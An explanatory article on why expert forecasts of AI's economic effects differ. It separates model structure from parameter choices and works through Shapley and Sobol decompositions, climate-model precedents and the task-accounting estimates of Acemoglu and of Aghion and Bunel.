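# Why expert AI forecasts differ: model structure versus parameter choices

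## How far AI forecasts differ, and two possible reasons

Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters publish very different numerical forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect the economy, when it will match people at their work, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Forecasts of economic growth with AI range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of about 30% a year. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) contrasts people who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade with people who expect this to take several decades or longer. Sceptical and concerned groups of forecasters have given probabilities of catastrophe that differ by more than a factor of 100.

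Experts' AI forecasts may differ because the experts reason in the same way but use different numbers, or because they reason in different ways. Most large disagreements probably involve both, and it is often hard to tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

### Structure and parameters

A forecasting model is a set of assumed causes, plus rules (usually equations) that turn those causes into a predicted outcome. Many people use a mental model without writing any equations.

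Suppose Ana and Ben are predicting how long a friend will take to drive 60 km to an airport. Both assume the friend will use the motorway, and both calculate the time by dividing the distance by the speed. Ana expects an average speed of 60 km/h and predicts an hour. Ben expects 40 km/h and predicts an hour and a half. They share a model **structure**, meaning which causes a model includes and the form of the equations that connect them. They disagree about a **parameter**, which is a number that goes into a model whose structure is already fixed.

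Carla thinks the friend will take the coast road, which is just as long but has a ferry crossing, so her formula is driving time plus waiting time. If she agrees with Ana about the speed and expects a 45-minute wait, she predicts a trip of 1 hour 45 minutes. Ana and Ben could study traffic speeds for a week without getting any closer to agreeing with Carla.

(The line between the two isn't perfectly sharp. If Carla sets the ferry wait to zero she gets Ana's formula back, so she could describe the whole argument as one about a parameter. Ana couldn't, because her formula has no place for a ferry.)

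### Productivity, levels and growth

Most of the growth forecasts are about productivity, which they measure in two ways. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. If a bakery makes more bread with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has gone up. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, which can also go up because the bakery bought another oven. Firms tend to invest more when a technology makes investment more profitable, so the same AI will usually raise labour productivity more than TFP.

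It also matters whether a forecast describes a gain in the *level* of output or a gain in its yearly *growth*. An economy that produces 100 units and grows by 2% a year will produce about 122 after ten years. If AI makes it 1.5% more productive once, it will produce about 124 and continue to grow at 2%. If AI instead adds 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, it will produce about 141.

Arnon (2025) forecasts something close to a pure level gain in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a brief from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that projects the effects of US policy. AI's contribution to yearly TFP growth starts at 0.01 percentage points in 2025, peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, and eventually fades to a little under 0.04. In this forecast, the economy is 1.5% larger in 2035 than it would have been without AI, and 3.7% larger in 2075.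 People who quote the forecast as "0.15 points a year" have divided 1.5% by ten, which gives a reasonable average but hides the rise and fall in AI's contribution.

### The published growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve of them lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, and the other two are 18% and 30%. The estimates are not independent. For example, the Bank for International Settlements based its assumption about productivity growth on two earlier estimates in the list.

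Seven of the fourteen are enough to show the range. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. His paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Arnon adapts that calculation. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), by the economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, combines similar inputs with a model of how industries supply one another. *AI and Growth* (2024), by Aghion and Bunel, gives one estimate from Acemoglu's formula and another by analogy with electricity and computing. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, adds up the effects on workers whom AI assists and workers whom it displaces.

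The two very large figures come from models in which machines can eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, simulate an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform every task humans can. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment in AI automates more tasks and the extra output funds more investment.

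| Source | Date | Figure | Horizon | Measure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Draft 2024, journal version 2025 | About 0.07 points a year (at most 0.66% in total) | Ten years | TFP | Forecast, as an upper limit |
| Arnon | September 2025 | 0.15 points a year on average (1.5% in total) | To 2035 | TFP and GDP | Forecast |
| *Miracle or Myth* | November 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | Ten years | TFP | Range across main scenarios |
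| Aghion and Bunel, by formula | June 2024 | 0.68 points a year | Ten years | TFP | Forecast |
| Aghion and Bunel, by analogy | June 2024 | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year | Ten years | Labour productivity | Forecast from past technologies |
| Hatzius and colleagues | March 2023 | Just under 1.5 points a year | Ten years, starting when about half of businesses use AI | Labour productivity | Forecast conditional on adoption |
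| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | 18% growth a year | Long run, with full automation within 20 years | Output | Scenario |
| *GATE* | March 2025 | About 30% growth a year | By 2035 | World output | Model result at default settings |

The figures in the third column are not directly comparable, because the last two rows give total growth rates and the others give additions to growth. Korinek and Suh's model produces growth of about 2% a year in its "business-as-usual" scenario, so its 18% is equivalent to an addition of about 16 percentage points.

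Mixing up totals and yearly rates causes larger errors. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the difference between Acemoglu and Korinek at 25-fold. That figure comes from dividing Korinek's 18% growth in a single year by the 0.71% ten-year total in Acemoglu's 2024 draft. With both as yearly rates, the ratio is well over 200.

Other gaps are smaller than they look. The same article contrasts Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points with an OECD figure of barely 0.5, and attributes the difference to how much regulation and inertia each side expects. But some of the difference comes from comparing different measures. Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman measured labour productivity, for which the OECD's *Miracle or Myth* gives 0.4 to 0.9 points, so the top of the OECD range is more than half of the Goldman figure.

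The Goldman figure also has no start date. Hatzius and colleagues noted that the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began about 20 years after the inventions, and they left the AI boost out of the bank's baseline forecasts because its size and timing were so uncertain. Later in 2023, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* did give dates, with a boost to US growth of 0.4 points by 2034. Goldman Sachs looks like a moderate forecaster if that number is quoted instead of the better-known 1.5.

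The two largest figures aren't really anyone's forecast. Korinek and Suh offer theirs as one scenario among four. GATE produces the 30% at its default settings, and Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as not personally predicting growth like that in the US over the next ten years, partly because the model might be wrong. The figures that economists put forward as estimates range from 0.07 to 1.5, a roughly twentyfold difference, and the TFP rows differ about tenfold. That is still a lot of disagreement about one technology over one decade, but it leaves much less to explain than a factor of 200 or 400.

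### Disagreement and uncertainty

A single forecaster can also give a wide range of numbers. Below, **disagreement** means the difference between forecasters' expected outcomes, and **uncertainty** means the spread of outcomes one forecaster thinks possible. Two people who both say "anywhere from 0 to 3 points, probably about 1" are very uncertain but agree. If one instead says "0.1, give or take a little" and the other says "2, give or take a little", they disagree a lot, though neither is very uncertain.

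Hatzius and colleagues thought the boost could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, depending on how difficult the tasks are that AI can do, how many workers it displaces and how fast firms adopt it. That tenfold range is uncertainty, inside one team. Aghion and Bunel's formula gives anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points, depending on which published studies supply the inputs. The bottom of their range is Acemoglu's estimate. So although their central figure is about ten times Acemoglu's, they don't treat Acemoglu's as impossible. (Their range shouldn't be mistaken for a confidence interval, though. Its ends come from setting the uncertain inputs all to their lowest values or all to their highest, and the truth would have to be oddly consistent to land at either.)

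Erdil's remark about GATE shows why the definition of disagreement refers to expected outcomes. A model's output can be far from what its builder expects, so people whose models produce different outputs may still expect the same outcomes.

### Why it matters where the spread comes from

If experts share a model structure but disagree about a number, researchers can measure it. Arnon takes 40% of US GDP to be exposed to AI, and Acemoglu takes 20%. Both start from the same published ratings of which tasks AI can do and differ mainly over which ratings should count. Workplace trials can show which choice is closer to the truth. Adoption is even easier to check because surveys can be repeated every year. One survey that Arnon uses found that 26.4% of US workers were using generative AI at work in the second half of 2024.

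Disagreements about a model's structure are harder to resolve than disagreements about its parameters. Arnon's calculation leaves out any effect of AI on innovation, and Aghion and Bunel say their estimates do too. If AI speeds up research, and the research produces better AI, measuring the exposed share of GDP more accurately won't reveal this feedback, because the formula has no term for it. Evidence on which the rival models make different predictions would help. AI Frontiers suggests checking whether research output begins to rise with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

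Such tests can take a long time to give an answer. AI Frontiers concedes that forecasts of explosive growth are about the trajectory, not about 2026. Two models can fit this year's data equally well and still differ by hundreds of percent in their forecasts of 2040 output.

Whether it makes sense to average two forecasts depends on why they differ. If two economists use the same formula but disagree about adoption, a figure between theirs is a reasonable guess. But Acemoglu's forecast and Korinek and Suh's come from different models, so their average, about 8 extra points of growth a year, describes neither of the economies they have in mind.

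### Question wording and the AI that forecasters have in mind

Some of the spread comes from how the questions are worded, not from model structure or parameter choices. One survey might ask when AI will be *able* to do every task that people do, while another asks when it will *have taken over* every occupation. The same person could consistently give answers decades apart, so the two surveys' respondents can seem to disagree even if they expect the same future.

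Forecasters can also use "AI" to mean different technologies. Arnon writes about generative AI, which produces text, code and images. Hatzius and colleagues assumed in their main estimate that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and that it couldn't automate outdoor or physical jobs. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* assumes that any task can be automated, given enough computing power and innovation. This assumption greatly affects growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations, where output grows by about 2% a year if some tasks can never be automated, but growth reaches 18% if full automation arrives within 20 years.

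Many of these numbers are therefore **conditional forecasts**, meaning forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another has happened, even where nobody labels them that way. A reader could consistently accept both Acemoglu's figure for AI that helps with a twentieth of all tasks and Korinek and Suh's figure for AI that does everything. The remaining disagreement would be about which kind of AI is coming, and when.

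Arnon estimates that AI saves about 25% of labour costs on the tasks concerned, based on an average of studies of tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot, which were already dated by late 2026. Arnon projects that the savings will grow to 40% over the coming decades. Someone who expects them to reach that level in a few years could keep Arnon's formula and get a bigger number sooner, but someone who expects AGI in a few years would probably want a different formula.

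## Methods for splitting a disagreement into its sources

When two forecasters have written down their models, the simplest way to find out why they disagree is to swap their parameter values. An analyst runs each forecaster's values through both models and gets four results instead of the original two.

### Swapping

In an invented example, forecaster A expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and forecaster B expects it to add 6. Model A multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the saving on each. Model B does the same but also includes the effect of AI speeding up research. Forecaster A has no figure for the research effect, so model B uses forecaster B's figure both when it is run with A's other figures and when it is run with B's.

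| | A's numbers | B's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Model B** | 0.3 | 6 |

A's and B's forecasts differ by 5.9 points. If the analyst starts from A's forecast and changes the parameters first, the result rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so the parameters account for 0.6 points of the gap and the model structure accounts for the other 5.3. If the analyst changes the structure first, the result rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so structure accounts for only 0.2 points and the parameters account for 5.7. The same four results can therefore support either the claim that the disagreement is 90% about structure or the claim that it is 97% about parameters.

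Both calculations are correct. On their own, B's numbers add 0.6 points and B's model adds 0.2, or 0.8 together. The remaining 5.1 points appear only when the two are combined, and the analyst attributes them to whichever one is changed last. Statisticians call this joint effect an **interaction**. Interactions can easily arise in AI forecasts, because the share of tasks AI can do matters much more if some of those tasks are research.

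A common solution is to average over the two orders. This attributes (0.6 + 5.7) / 2 = 3.15 points to the numbers and (5.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.75 to structure, which add up to 5.9. This is the **Shapley** average, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, adapted it to help economists divide inequality among its causes.

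Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, give the version for any number of inputs. In the notation of the example, let *f*(*s*) be the result when the inputs in the set *s* have switched from A's version to B's and the rest haven't. With *n* inputs, the contribution of input *j* is

$$C_j=\sum_{s\,\not\ni\, j}\frac{|s|!\,(n-|s|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(s\cup\{j\})-f(s)\bigr]$$

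The term in square brackets is the effect of switching *j* after the inputs in *s* have been switched. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before *j*. With two inputs, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weights are 1/3 when *j* is switched first, 1/6 for each of the two ways it can be switched second, and 1/3 when it is switched last. The number of runs doubles with every extra input, so ten inputs need 1,024 runs. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping inputs to reduce that number.

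They also list four properties that only this method combines. The contributions add up to the whole disagreement, and they don't depend on the order in which the inputs are changed. An input that never changes the result gets a contribution of zero. Contributions also scale with the outcome, so measuring growth in different units doesn't change any input's share.

These are good properties, but splitting an interaction equally is still a convention, and nothing in the table shows that half of the 5.1 points belongs to the numbers. It is better to publish all four results, because the averages alone hide the fact that neither the numbers nor the model would produce much of this disagreement on its own.

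### The choice of scale

The averages also depend on how the analyst measures the gap. B's forecast is 5.9 points higher than A's and 60 times as high. An analyst who wants to explain the factor of 60 should work in logarithms. B's numbers multiply the result by 7 if they are substituted first and by 20 if they are substituted second. B's model multiplies it by 3 if substituted first and by about 8.6 if substituted second. Averaging the logarithms attributes about 60% of the gap to the numbers and 40% to structure, compared with 53% and 47% on the ordinary scale.

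The order matters much less in logarithms. The numbers' share runs from 48% to 73% depending on the order, where on the ordinary scale it ran from 10% to 97%. When forecasts differ by factors of ten or a hundred, logarithms are probably the more natural choice, since on the ordinary scale the one enormous result dominates everything. But a finance ministry that wants to know how much tax revenue to expect cares about points of growth. (Logarithms also can't handle a forecaster who expects AI to have no effect, because zero has no logarithm.)

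### The law of total variance

Swapping works well for two people. For a dozen models, each with many plausible sets of numbers, analysts usually do a **variance decomposition**, which splits the total spread of forecasts into parts that add up to the whole. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If *Y* is the forecast and *M* is the model that produced it, the law of total variance is

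$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid M]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M)\bigr]$$

The first term is the variance of the models' average results. The second is the variance of the results within each model, averaged across models.

For example, suppose an analyst gives two models equal weight and runs each with a cautious and a bold set of parameter values. The first model gives 1 and 3, and the second gives 3 and 9. Their averages are 2 and 6, each 2 away from the overall mean of 4, so the variance between models is 4. The variances within the models are 1 and 9, which average 5. The total variance is 9, and differences between models account for 4/9 of it, or 44%.

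Standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances, can't be used to calculate these shares because they don't add up to the total. In the example, the standard deviation is 2 for the model averages and about 2.2 within models, but the total is 3, not 4.2. Dividing 2 by 3 gives 67%, which is easy to mistake for the share that models account for.

If *M* stands for the forecaster instead of the model, the formula separates disagreement between forecasters (the first term) from their average uncertainty (the second term). Karger and co-authors (2026) extend this idea to split economists' forecasts into four parts.

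### Sobol indices

The within-model variance in the example, 5, isn't all due to the numbers. Moving from cautious to bold numbers adds 2 to the first model's result and 6 to the second's, so there is an interaction again. Grouping the four results by numbers instead of by model shows how big it is. The averages are then 2 for the cautious numbers and 6 for the bold ones, which again gives a variance of 4 between groups and 5 within them. So structure alone accounts for 4, numbers alone for 4, and the interaction for the remaining 1. The law of total variance includes that 1 in the within-group term whether the results are grouped by model or by numbers.

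**Sobol indices**, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, keep the interaction separate. They are a form of **sensitivity analysis**, which means changing a model's inputs to see which of them move its output most. The first-order index of an input *X<sub>i</sub>* is

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_i)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

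This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of *X<sub>i</sub>* and nothing else. (Measures of how much a question's answer is worth to a forecaster start from a similar idea.) The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input *except* *X<sub>i</sub>*:

$$T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{\text{all but }i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

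*Estimating Shapley Effects in Big-Data Emulation and Regression Settings* (2023) gives the full decomposition behind these formulas. The total variance is the sum of one term for each input, each pair of inputs, each group of three, and so on. An input's first-order index includes only its own term, while its total index includes every term that involves it.

In the example, structure and numbers each have a first-order index of 4/9 and a total index of 5/9. The difference of 1/9 is the interaction between them. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) gives the usual interpretation that an input acts on its own if its two indices are close and interacts strongly with other inputs if they are far apart. An analyst can safely fix an input at a default value if its *total* index is low. A low first-order index isn't enough, because the input may still matter a lot in combination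 with others.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the method to a model of whether AI could set off a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research without extra computer chips or human researchers. Tadepalli draws 200,000 combinations of six inputs and records whether the acceleration happens in each. Learning how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the variance in that yes-or-no outcome. Learning the other five inputs instead would remove 24%, leaving 76%, which is efficiency's total index. The difference between 76% and 45% is the 31% of the variance that comes from efficiency interacting with the other inputs.

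The interaction is large because the model's result depends on how two growth rates compare. Efficiency has to grow faster than the research effort that goes into it, or progress slows down. (A second condition concerns how fast AI takes over new research tasks.) Efficiency growth of 0.9 a year is enough if research effort grows at 0.8, but not if it grows at 1.0.

Sobol indices are shares of the variance only if the inputs are independent. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that with dependent inputs an analyst can still calculate the indices but can no longer read them as percentages. Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because the estimates come from unrelated data. Independence would be harder to defend for a group of experts, whose numbers tend to correlate with their models. Someone who thinks AI will speed up research probably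 also thinks it will be able to do more tasks.

The alternative for dependent inputs is to apply Shapley's averaging to the variance. The resulting shares, called "Shapley effects", add up to 100% whether or not the inputs are dependent. But an input that doesn't affect the result can get a positive share because it moves together with one that does.

### When structure can be rewritten as a parameter

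All of these methods assume that the analyst knows which differences are structural, but whether a difference counts as structural often depends on how someone chose to write the model down.

One of Tadepalli's inputs is the **elasticity of substitution** between research tasks, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It ranges from 0, where the scarcest task limits overall progress, to 0.83, where substitution is fairly easy. An economist could reasonably call these two extremes different theories of how research works, but in Tadepalli's table they are values of a single parameter, which has a first-order index of 0.02.

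The model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) can represent either a country that owns the AI its economy runs on or one that pays foreigners to use it. The two cases differ only in the share of AI intellectual property that foreigners own, which is a single parameter, but Wossnig finds that they need almost opposite tax policies.

Forecasters A and B could both adopt model B, with A setting the research effect to zero. This reproduces model A, just as Carla's route to the airport becomes Ana's if the ferry wait is zero. The two forecasters would then share a structure, and the entire 5.9-point gap would come from parameter values. The structural share would fall from 47% to zero, even though neither forecaster had changed their mind about AI. Audoly and colleagues explicitly let "removing" an input mean either setting a parameter to a fixed value or leaving out a component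 of the model, and the arithmetic in their formula is the same either way.

The percentage of this disagreement that is structural therefore depends on which common model the analyst uses, but the split is still useful. Suppose the analyst uses model B for everyone and swaps the research effect separately from the other numbers. With no research effect, A's other numbers give 0.1 and B's give 0.7. With B's research effect, they give 0.3 and 6. These are the four results from the first table, so the Shapley average still assigns 2.75 points to the research effect and 3.15 to everything else. The only change is that the research effect is now labelled a parameter difference instead of a structural one. A and B still learn that they should talk about research, and roughly how much of the gap depends on it.

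An estimated zero also differs in practice from a zero that results from leaving a term out. Arnon, for example, left out innovation without having found that AI has no effect on it. A forecaster who omits a term might give a positive number if asked, which would be worth knowing before describing the disagreement as one between rival theories.

Stating the common model doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. A variance decomposition needs a probability distribution for the research effect, and the shares will depend on whether the analyst puts half of the probability on exactly zero or spreads it smoothly over a range. Anything the common model leaves out also automatically gets a share of zero. For example, Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers, so Tadepalli warns that it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for training or experiments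 would prevent the acceleration. Many sceptics raise that objection, but it contributes nothing to the model's variance.

### The precedent in climate economics

Climate economists have tried this on **integrated assessment models**, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. (Epoch AI borrowed the term for *GATE*.) In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) varied the same three inputs in six of the best-known models: population growth, productivity growth, and how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles.

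Each modelling team ran its model on a grid of five values for each of three inputs, making 125 combinations. The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each model's results as a fast substitute for the slow model. They drew a million sets of inputs from probability distributions and ran each set through all six equations.

The models' median forecasts of warming by 2100 are similar, ranging from 3.6 to 4.2°C, while the middle 80% of results from one model, DICE, range from about 2.6 to 5.4°C. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about parameters matters more than differences in model structure for every outcome but one.

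| Outcome | Standard deviation of model averages, divided by total standard deviation | Share of variance between models |
|---|---|---|
| World output in 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide concentration in 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Temperature rise by 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions in 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Economic damage in 2100 (three models) | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020 (three models) | 0.80 | 64% |

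The paper presents the middle column as fractions of the variance, but according to a note under the table, they are ratios of standard deviations. The last column squares them to give shares of the variance. Models therefore account for about 7% of the variance in temperature, not 26%, which strengthens the paper's main conclusion.

The exception is the **social cost of carbon**, which is the value today of all the future harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Only three of the models calculate it. Two give medians of $18 and $15 a ton, and the third, FUND, gives $2 because it uses a different equation for the damage from warming.

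Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, studied this one outcome and put much more emphasis on structure. They collected 1,823 estimates from 147 papers and recorded how each was made, including whether the model contained any of nine structural features, such as damage to the economy's growth rate and not just to its level. They used a regression to split the variance of the logarithm of the estimates. Discounting (how much less a future harm counts than a present one) and the parameters of the damage equation made up 35% of the variance the regression could explain. Most of the rest came from structural choices, including 13% from growth-rate damage alone. In a related exercise, adding all nine features to a specification with the standard structure raised the median estimate from $124 to $245 a ton.

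The two papers conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both find that structure accounts for more than half of the disagreement about the social cost of carbon. Structure matters more for this cost than for temperature because the calculation has extra steps, converting warming to damage and future damage to present value, and economists have proposed very different equations for them.

The two studies also sampled different model structures. Gillingham and colleagues used six established models, and they suspect that the central forecasts are so similar partly because modellers had revised them after earlier comparisons. Moore and colleagues used a literature in which most papers add one or two new features to a simpler model and report the effect, so many of the estimates were produced to study structural changes.

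The nesting problem also applies here. Moore and colleagues recorded growth-rate damage as present or absent, so it counted as structure. A researcher who recorded how much of the damage persists, allowing zero as a value, would have treated it as a parameter and found a lower share for structure in the same 147 papers.

A further difference affects what AI forecasters can learn from the comparison. The widest input distribution in the six-model study was for economic growth, and it came from a survey of 13 economists. Gillingham and colleagues set its width by averaging how unsure each economist was, so it measures uncertainty and leaves out the disagreement between them. Their result therefore shows that a single well-informed person should worry more about the inputs than about which of the six models to use. It doesn't show that climate economists who disagree do so because they prefer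 different inputs. (Moore and colleagues don't measure disagreement cleanly either. Their regression removes each paper's average, so it mostly compares estimates that the same team made under different assumptions.)

### The lack of an AI equivalent

Nobody seems to have published an AI equivalent of the six-model study, with several independently built models running on common inputs. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the field lacks independent validation of influential models. They argue that these models deserve the kind of scrutiny climate models get, and that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. They also note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often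 reach very different conclusions, so different information can't be the whole explanation.

Existing analyses each work within a single model. GATE's users can change its parameters in an online tool, but not its equations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs one model under a modest, a substantial and an extreme path for AI, so the differences between its results are entirely due to inputs. Tadepalli and Wossnig each calculate Sobol indices for one model.

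Others explain the spread without estimating how much each source contributes. AI Frontiers attributes the gap between growth forecasts to disagreement about three mechanisms: which tasks AI can do, how much institutions slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. The first two could be parameters in a formula like Acemoglu's, as the share of tasks and the rate of adoption. Only the third clearly needs a new term.

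An AI version of the six-model study would also need inputs that every model accepts, and these were already hard to find for climate. Gillingham and colleagues planned to vary productivity directly, but the models represented technology so differently that no common input existed. They instead asked each team to adjust its own technology settings until output per person grew at the required rate. This made the runs comparable, but it also meant that the models produced similar growth almost by design, which is why structure explains only 2% of the variance in output.

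The obvious common input for AI models would be the share of tasks that machines can do in each future year. Acemoglu's formula takes a share like that as given, while GATE calculates it within a feedback loop between investment and automation. Giving both models the same yearly shares would make them comparable, but it would also switch off GATE's loop, which is one of the main things their builders disagree about.

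## Productivity estimates that share one formula

Among published AI forecasts, Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's are about the closest match to Ana's and Ben's. Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add 0.07 points a year to TFP growth, and Aghion and Bunel forecast 0.68. Both forecasts are the product of the same four numbers, so the tenfold gap must come from the values chosen for them. The economists Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing one in a literature whose forecasts range from 0.12 to 3.5 points of labour productivity growth a year.

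### From tasks to GDP

The formula comes from **Hulten's theorem**, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose firms spend $100 producing some output, and $5 of that goes on bookkeeping. AI then cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20%. The same output now costs $99, so each dollar of inputs produces about 1% more. That 1% is bookkeeping's share of costs times the saving, or 0.05 × 0.20. Adding up over all tasks gives

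$$\frac{\Delta\text{TFP}}{\text{TFP}}\approx\sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is task *i*'s share of GDP and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the proportional fall in its cost.

The theorem is useful because it lets economists ignore how firms rearrange their work. If bookkeeping gets cheaper, firms may do more of it and less of something else. But they had already chosen the cheapest mix they could find, so changing it slightly saves almost nothing extra. This holds only when the savings are small and markets work reasonably well.

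Acemoglu applies the theorem to a **task-based model**, in which people or machines do each of the many tasks that go into output. If AI affects only some tasks, the sum above is the GDP share of those tasks times the average saving on them. Nobody can observe either number for the next ten years, so each gets split into two that studies might be able to estimate. The affected share is the share of GDP in tasks that are exposed to AI (*E*), times the fraction of those for which AI is worth paying for (*P*). The average saving is the saving on labour (*L*) times labour's share of the cost (*λ*), because AI in this model saves people's time and not buildings or machinery. So

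$$\text{ten-year TFP gain}=E\times P\times L\times\lambda$$

(Multiplying averages like this is exact only if the quantities are unrelated across tasks. Firms will presumably automate first where they save the most, so the product is probably a little too low.)

### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Acemoglu's numbers give 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over ten years. The journal version of his paper has a slightly lower ceiling, 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel's numbers give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or about 6.8%.

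| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 49% |
| Share of those worth automating | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 34% |
| Saving on labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labour share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 | 0% |
| **Ten-year gain** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **9.7** | **100%** |

The last column is the logarithm of each ratio divided by the logarithm of 9.7. It appears in neither paper but can be calculated from their published inputs alone.

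Because the formula is a product, these log-scale shares don't depend on the order in which an analyst swaps the inputs. On the ordinary scale, exposure accounts for 23% of the gap if swapped first and 75% if swapped last. But its average share across all orders (the Shapley average) is 47%, so the choice of scale makes hardly any difference in this case.

The labour share contributes nothing to the disagreement because Aghion and Bunel found no better study and kept Acemoglu's value of 0.57. That value could still be wrong, and splitting the disagreement into its parts wouldn't reveal the error because both sides use the same number.

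### The share of tasks exposed to AI

Acemoglu's 19.9% is based on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rated whether access to a large language model would at least halve the time a task takes. The paper estimated that a language model alone could make about 15% of US workers' tasks significantly faster at the same quality. With software built on top of the model, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. Acemoglu's figure is much closer to the first estimate.

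Aghion and Bunel knew of that figure and of another study that found 18.5% for advanced countries, but they use 60% in their main estimate and don't explain why. The 60% comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Aghion and Bunel treat it as a share of tasks that is probably close to the share of GDP.

Pizzinelli and colleagues rank occupations by how far AI's applications overlap with the human abilities each occupation needs, and call those above the median "high exposure". About 60% of American workers are in high-exposure occupations, but this is a share of workers, not of tasks.

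Because the cut-off is the median, half of all occupations would count as highly exposed whether AI could do almost nothing or almost everything. The measure works well for comparing countries, which is what Pizzinelli and colleagues wanted to do. In India, for example, only 26% of workers are in highly exposed occupations, largely because so many work in farming. But the measure can't be used to estimate what fraction of American GDP AI will affect.

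About half of the gap between these two forecasts comes from one input, which measures something different in Aghion and Bunel's estimate than in Acemoglu's. Replacing Aghion and Bunel's figure with Acemoglu's 19.9%, and changing nothing else, lowers their estimate from 0.68 points a year to 0.23.

The 60% figure may still be reasonable, because Eloundou and colleagues' estimate for language models with added software is nearly as large and does measure a share of tasks. An economist who used 0.50 on those grounds, with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, would get 0.57 points a year. The choice of figure depends on whether to count language models alone or to include the software that people build around them, and there seems to be little reason to leave that software out of a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

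### The share worth automating

Acemoglu's second number comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024). They studied computer vision (AI that interprets images) because its costs were better understood than those of other kinds of AI. They identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses outside farming, such as checking products for defects, and surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would have to be. Then they compared the cost of building and running such a system for five years with the pay of the people it would replace.

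In one example, a bakery has five bakers who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, but a typical system costs nearly $1.8 million in engineering work alone, plus about $240,000 a year to maintain. The bakery should therefore leave the checks to its bakers, and most firms should do the same in most cases. Only 23% of the pay that goes to visual tasks is for work that firms could profitably automate. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80% of such tasks are technically feasible to automate, and the cost of adapting AI to each business explains the drop to 23%.

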